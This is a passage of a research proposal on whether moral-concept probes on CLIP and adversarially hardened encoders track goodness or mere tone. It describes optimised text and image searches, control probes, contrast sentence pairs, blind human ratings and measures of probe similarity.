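The search starts from the same 200 sentences for each probe. Half are neutral and half describe clear wrongs such as theft, so the search must have added any good deed in the result. It runs five times from each sentence and keeps the best result, because results vary a lot by chance. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated a GCG search from the same text, the gap between the best and worst runs was typically 20% of the highest activation in any natural example.

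Their own search method, ADAPT, beat GCG on 70% of 486 features, and raters found its results easier to interpret. But ADAPT first builds its own starting texts, and researchers would have to skip that stage. A run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor with a 2-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 1,000 runs per probe would take about 22 hours, though CLIP's text encoder is much smaller and would probably take less time.

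A probe's raw scores depend on the length of $w$, so comparing probes fairly means measuring each score in standard deviations of that probe's scores on a common set of ordinary sentences.

To keep the text fluent, *ContextBench* selects the highest-scoring text whose average cross-entropy under a language model is between 3 and 9. Very low values usually mean that the text repeats a word, and very high ones mean gibberish. On a sample of texts, this measure agreed closely with human ratings of fluency (a correlation of 0.94). But the upper limit is generous. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, so a value of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100. Researchers could use the ETHICS sentences to set a stricter limit.

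Such a rule can make text readable whatever the probe tracks, so each search should also run without it. The results found without the rule should be used to compare readability, and those found with it are better for comparing subject matter.

The search will sometimes find shortcuts. In one *ContextBench* task, it had to edit a story about a healthcare plan so that a model would describe the plan as "rash" instead of "sound". It produced a nonsensical sentence containing "fever headache", which fits the medical meaning of "rash". A search against a moral probe might find "good weather". Such results belong in the data because they show that the probe responds to the word "good" as well as, or instead of, good acts.

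### An image version

If optimised text is gibberish, the cause could be the probe or the difficulty of searching over words. Running the test on images helps to tell these apart, because pixels can change gradually.

CLIP maps text and images into the same space, so a classifier trained on sentences can also score photographs. Jeong and colleagues trained one on about 13,000 ETHICS items and tested it on existing image collections and on 2,172 new pictures of crime, antisocial behaviour and pollution. With CLIP ViT-B/32, it reached an F-measure (a score lowered by both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.96 on the new pictures. But those were all chosen to be immoral, so a classifier that called everything immoral would also do well. On a psychology collection that also includes good and neutral photographs, it reached 0.59. It also rated manspreading as more immoral than vandalising a car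 (0.837 against 0.811).

People agreed with the classifier to some extent. In a study with 172 participants, photographs it had flagged in ImageNet got a median immorality rating of 3.14 out of 5, compared with 1.91 for everyday photographs from MS-COCO and 4.10 for the new pictures.

This experiment needs a linear probe, but Jeong and colleagues' classifier has a hidden layer. *Ensuring Visual Commonsense Morality for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) uses a similar classifier to score generated images. The output of that classifier's hidden layer levels off for large inputs, so a search for extreme scores could stall there.

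Ganz and Elad show how to attach such a probe to a hardened image encoder. They trained the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32 against image changes of up to distance 1.5, roughly 1/255 per colour value, and kept the text encoder frozen. A probe trained on the frozen text encoder can therefore score the hardened encoder's images directly.

Ganz and Elad used each encoder with a program that adjusts a set of curves until the drawing matches a caption. A separate CLIP model then matched each drawing to one of 100 captions. It chose the right caption for 32% of the drawings made with the hardened encoder and 1% of those made with the ordinary one. When the program also altered the drawing at random during the search, the figures were 72% and 70%, although a different judging model still showed a clear gap (52% against 31%). The image search should therefore be run both with and without such alterations,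 to avoid attributing to hardening a difference that comes from the search.

The FARE image encoder for ViT-L/14 may suit the design even better, since *Robustness in Both Domains* has already paired it with LEAF's text encoder. Both produce embeddings close to those of the original encoders, so one set of probe weights could score texts and images on ordinary and robust encoders. The constant $b$ may need refitting, because a photograph and its caption typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Refitting it would not affect the search, since $b$ does not change the gradient of a linear probe's score.

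*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* reports that different random starts give different pictures for the same target, some of them mirrored, but with the same content. Running several starts per probe would show whether a moral probe's pictures are as consistent. Pictures cannot replace text, because they rarely show consent or motive. For example, a woman holding out a wallet might be returning it or handing it to a robber.

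### Control probes

Researchers also need to know what the search produces when there is no moral concept to find. They can test this with arbitrary labels, a control that comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label, used the same label wherever the word appeared, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random-label task.

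Selectivity does not carry over directly to whole sentences. A probe on words can reuse labels it has memorised, because words recur in the test data. But most test sentences are new, so a probe trained on shuffled sentence labels will get about half of the test sentences right however much it has memorised. In this experiment, the shuffled-label probe gives the search a target with the same encoder, sentences and training procedure but no concept to learn.

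A more careful shuffle can preserve the link between the labels and a rival concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success from a model's internal states. Such a probe could do well by recognising a state's position alone, so one of the controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate the same. For a moral probe, researchers could group the training sentences by how pleasant their tone is and shuffle the labels within each group. If 80% of the most pleasant sentences were labelled "good" before, 80% still would be, but within a group the label would no longer depend on what anyone did. Text optimised against a probe trained on these labels would show how much tone alone can change a probe's score.

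Control probes have two weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the probe reads a randomly initialised model. The result therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, so the ordinary encoder and LEAF's encoder each need their own controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a task with random labels can be fairly trivial and unlike natural language. "Love", for example, can be a noun or a verb, but in Hewitt and Liang's control it always has the same label.

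Probes for rival concepts avoid that objection. Cho and colleagues wrote morally neutral sentences that vary in pleasantness to test whether tone explains why moral content affects a model's judgements of other kinds of value. Researchers could use these sentences for a probe of pleasant tone. Across 30 combinations of models and sentence sets, the average correlation was 0.28 for pleasantness and 0.48 for morality. The models evidently did not treat the two as the same, though tone may have contributed in some of them. Probes for social approval and legality would need new sentences.

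Each rival probe also needs its own set of matched neutral sentences. Reblitz-Richardson's six non-moral probes had almost perpendicular directions when each property had its own set. When six such probes shared one set of 40 neutral sentences, their average cosine similarity was 0.53, higher than that of the moral probes. A moral probe and a tone probe could therefore look alike just because they shared neutral sentences.

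### Pairs that reverse the verdict

Optimised text shows where a probe's score is highest. To test whether the score depends on what makes an act wrong, researchers need pairs of sentences that differ by a few words but have opposite moral verdicts. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of examples close to an original, each with its correct label. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every example right. If a probe gives both sentences in every pair the same label, it gets one of each pair right, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero.

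Large ordinary datasets do not reliably remove this fault. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) uses examples that people edited to change the correct answer. One task is to decide how two sentences are logically related. A model trained on 500,000 unedited examples scored 90.4% on unedited test data and 64.3% on the edited versions. With only 8,300 training examples, accuracy on the edited versions was 55.4% if none of the training examples were edited and 67.1% if most were. In the moral experiment, the pairs should stay out of training so they remain a fair test.

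Reblitz-Richardson has already written 200 moral pairs. The two versions in each pair share a verb and differ by one or two mild words, which change the motive, the target, the consequence or somebody's role. In one pair, a girl lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. On OLMo-2 1B, probes trained on three of these four kinds of change got 84.8% right on the fourth, compared with 59.8% for a classifier that only considers which words appear. Probes on CLIP may do much worse, because CLIP tends to treat a caption as a bag of words. If they cannot beat the word-based classifier, researchers would have to harden a language model instead.

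Several people should check the verdicts. One act labeled good is a judge accepting a gift to free an innocent prisoner, which sounds like a bribe. Another, labeled bad, is giving the last loaf of bread to a wealthy stranger, which is not clearly wrong. Many of the pairs also don't separate goodness from tone, because the better act is described with a more pleasant word, such as "protect" rather than "humiliate". The set needs more pairs in which the better act sounds worse, such as telling a customer "a painful truth" rather than "a comforting lie" about a contract.

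The pairs should also vary in which feature they reverse. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that people who edit examples often rely on simple patterns and change only some of the features that matter. If every pair reversed a motive, a probe could pass without responding to consent. Researchers should therefore report results separately for each type of reversal.

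### Blind ratings

Raters see the optimised texts in random order, mixed with real sentences and with text from the control probes, and do not know which is which. One group writes down what happens in each text and rates its readability from 1 to 5. A different group rates how good the act is and how pleasant the writing is, with the option to answer "cannot tell". Separate groups make it less likely that raters will judge an act to be good because the text is fluent. A third group could judge plain summaries of the acts, which would remove most of the tone.

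With 200 texts per probe, the experiment would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share judged good from 50% to 65%, assuming the texts are independent. Disagreement between raters may be a bigger problem. Cardoso and colleagues' three raters had an explanation of each feature, which moral raters would not have, and still reached an agreement of only 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

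### Measures of concept change

The simplest measure is the angle between the ordinary and the head-hardened probe's directions. But two probes can point in quite different directions and still give nearly the same scores. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations on ordinary text, the correlation between the scores of probes $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

$$\rho=\frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_1}\;\sqrt{w_2^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2}}$$

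Suppose two probes have directions $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_2=(1,1)$, and the two activations are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The directions are 45 degrees apart, but the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.995 because the second activation hardly varies. Researchers should report both the angle and the correlation, because a search can push the second activation far outside its usual range. Only the correlation is safe for comparing a probe on the original encoder with one on LEAF's, since the same direction may not mean the same thing in both.

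Probes will differ somewhat because of the sentences they were trained on. Reblitz-Richardson refitted each moral probe on 200 random resamples of its data and called a direction stable if its average cosine similarity with the original was above 0.8. If two refitted probes each have a similarity of 0.8 with the original and their errors are independent, their similarity with each other is only about 0.64. Hardening has changed the probe's direction only if ordinary and hardened probes from different resamples are clearly less similar than two ordinary probes from different resamples.

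Disagreement on the edited pairs is easier to interpret, because it shows which moral differences a probe has started or stopped detecting. Such changes may not show up in overall accuracy, since two probes that each get 160 of 200 pairs right could still disagree on as many as 80.

Finally, researchers can harden several probes against different perturbation sets, such as typos, changes of name and place, human-approved paraphrases, and small changes to the activations. If hardening removes accidental patterns and leaves a common concept, these probes should become more alike than ordinary probes trained on different resamples of the data. The common concept could still be tone, so researchers need to use the edited pairs to check what the probes converged on.

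The comparison is fairer if the probes are about equally robust. Reblitz-Richardson measures robustness as the smallest amount of random noise that, when added to the activations, brings a probe's accuracy below 60%. The noise has to be scaled to the typical size of the activations, which in OLMo-2 1B grows about eightfold from early to late layers. Otherwise a probe can seem robust just because the activations at its layer are larger.

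### Possible outcomes

The results are most informative in combination. "Hardened probes" here covers both the head-hardened and the encoder-hardened probe, which may well give different outcomes.

| Text from the hardened probes | Edited pairs and controls | What this would support |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, and about good acts, including unpleasant or unpopular ones | The ordinary and hardened probes agree on nearly all pairs and get most of them right | The ordinary probe already tracked something close to goodness, and hardening made it visible |
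| Readable, and about good acts | The hardened probes get many pairs right that the ordinary probe gets wrong | Hardening improved the concept, so the text is evidence only about the hardened probes |
| Readable but merely pleasant | The text resembles the tone probe's, and the hardened probes fail on pairs where the better act sounds worse | The hardened probes track tone; if the ordinary probe gets those pairs right, hardening caused the change |
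| Readable, but with no consistent subject | Probes with shuffled labels give equally readable text | Readability comes from the encoder or the search and is not evidence of a moral concept |
| Gibberish, although the optimised images are recognisable | The hardened probes do well on the pairs | The text search is the likely obstacle, and the gibberish is weak evidence against the probes' concept |
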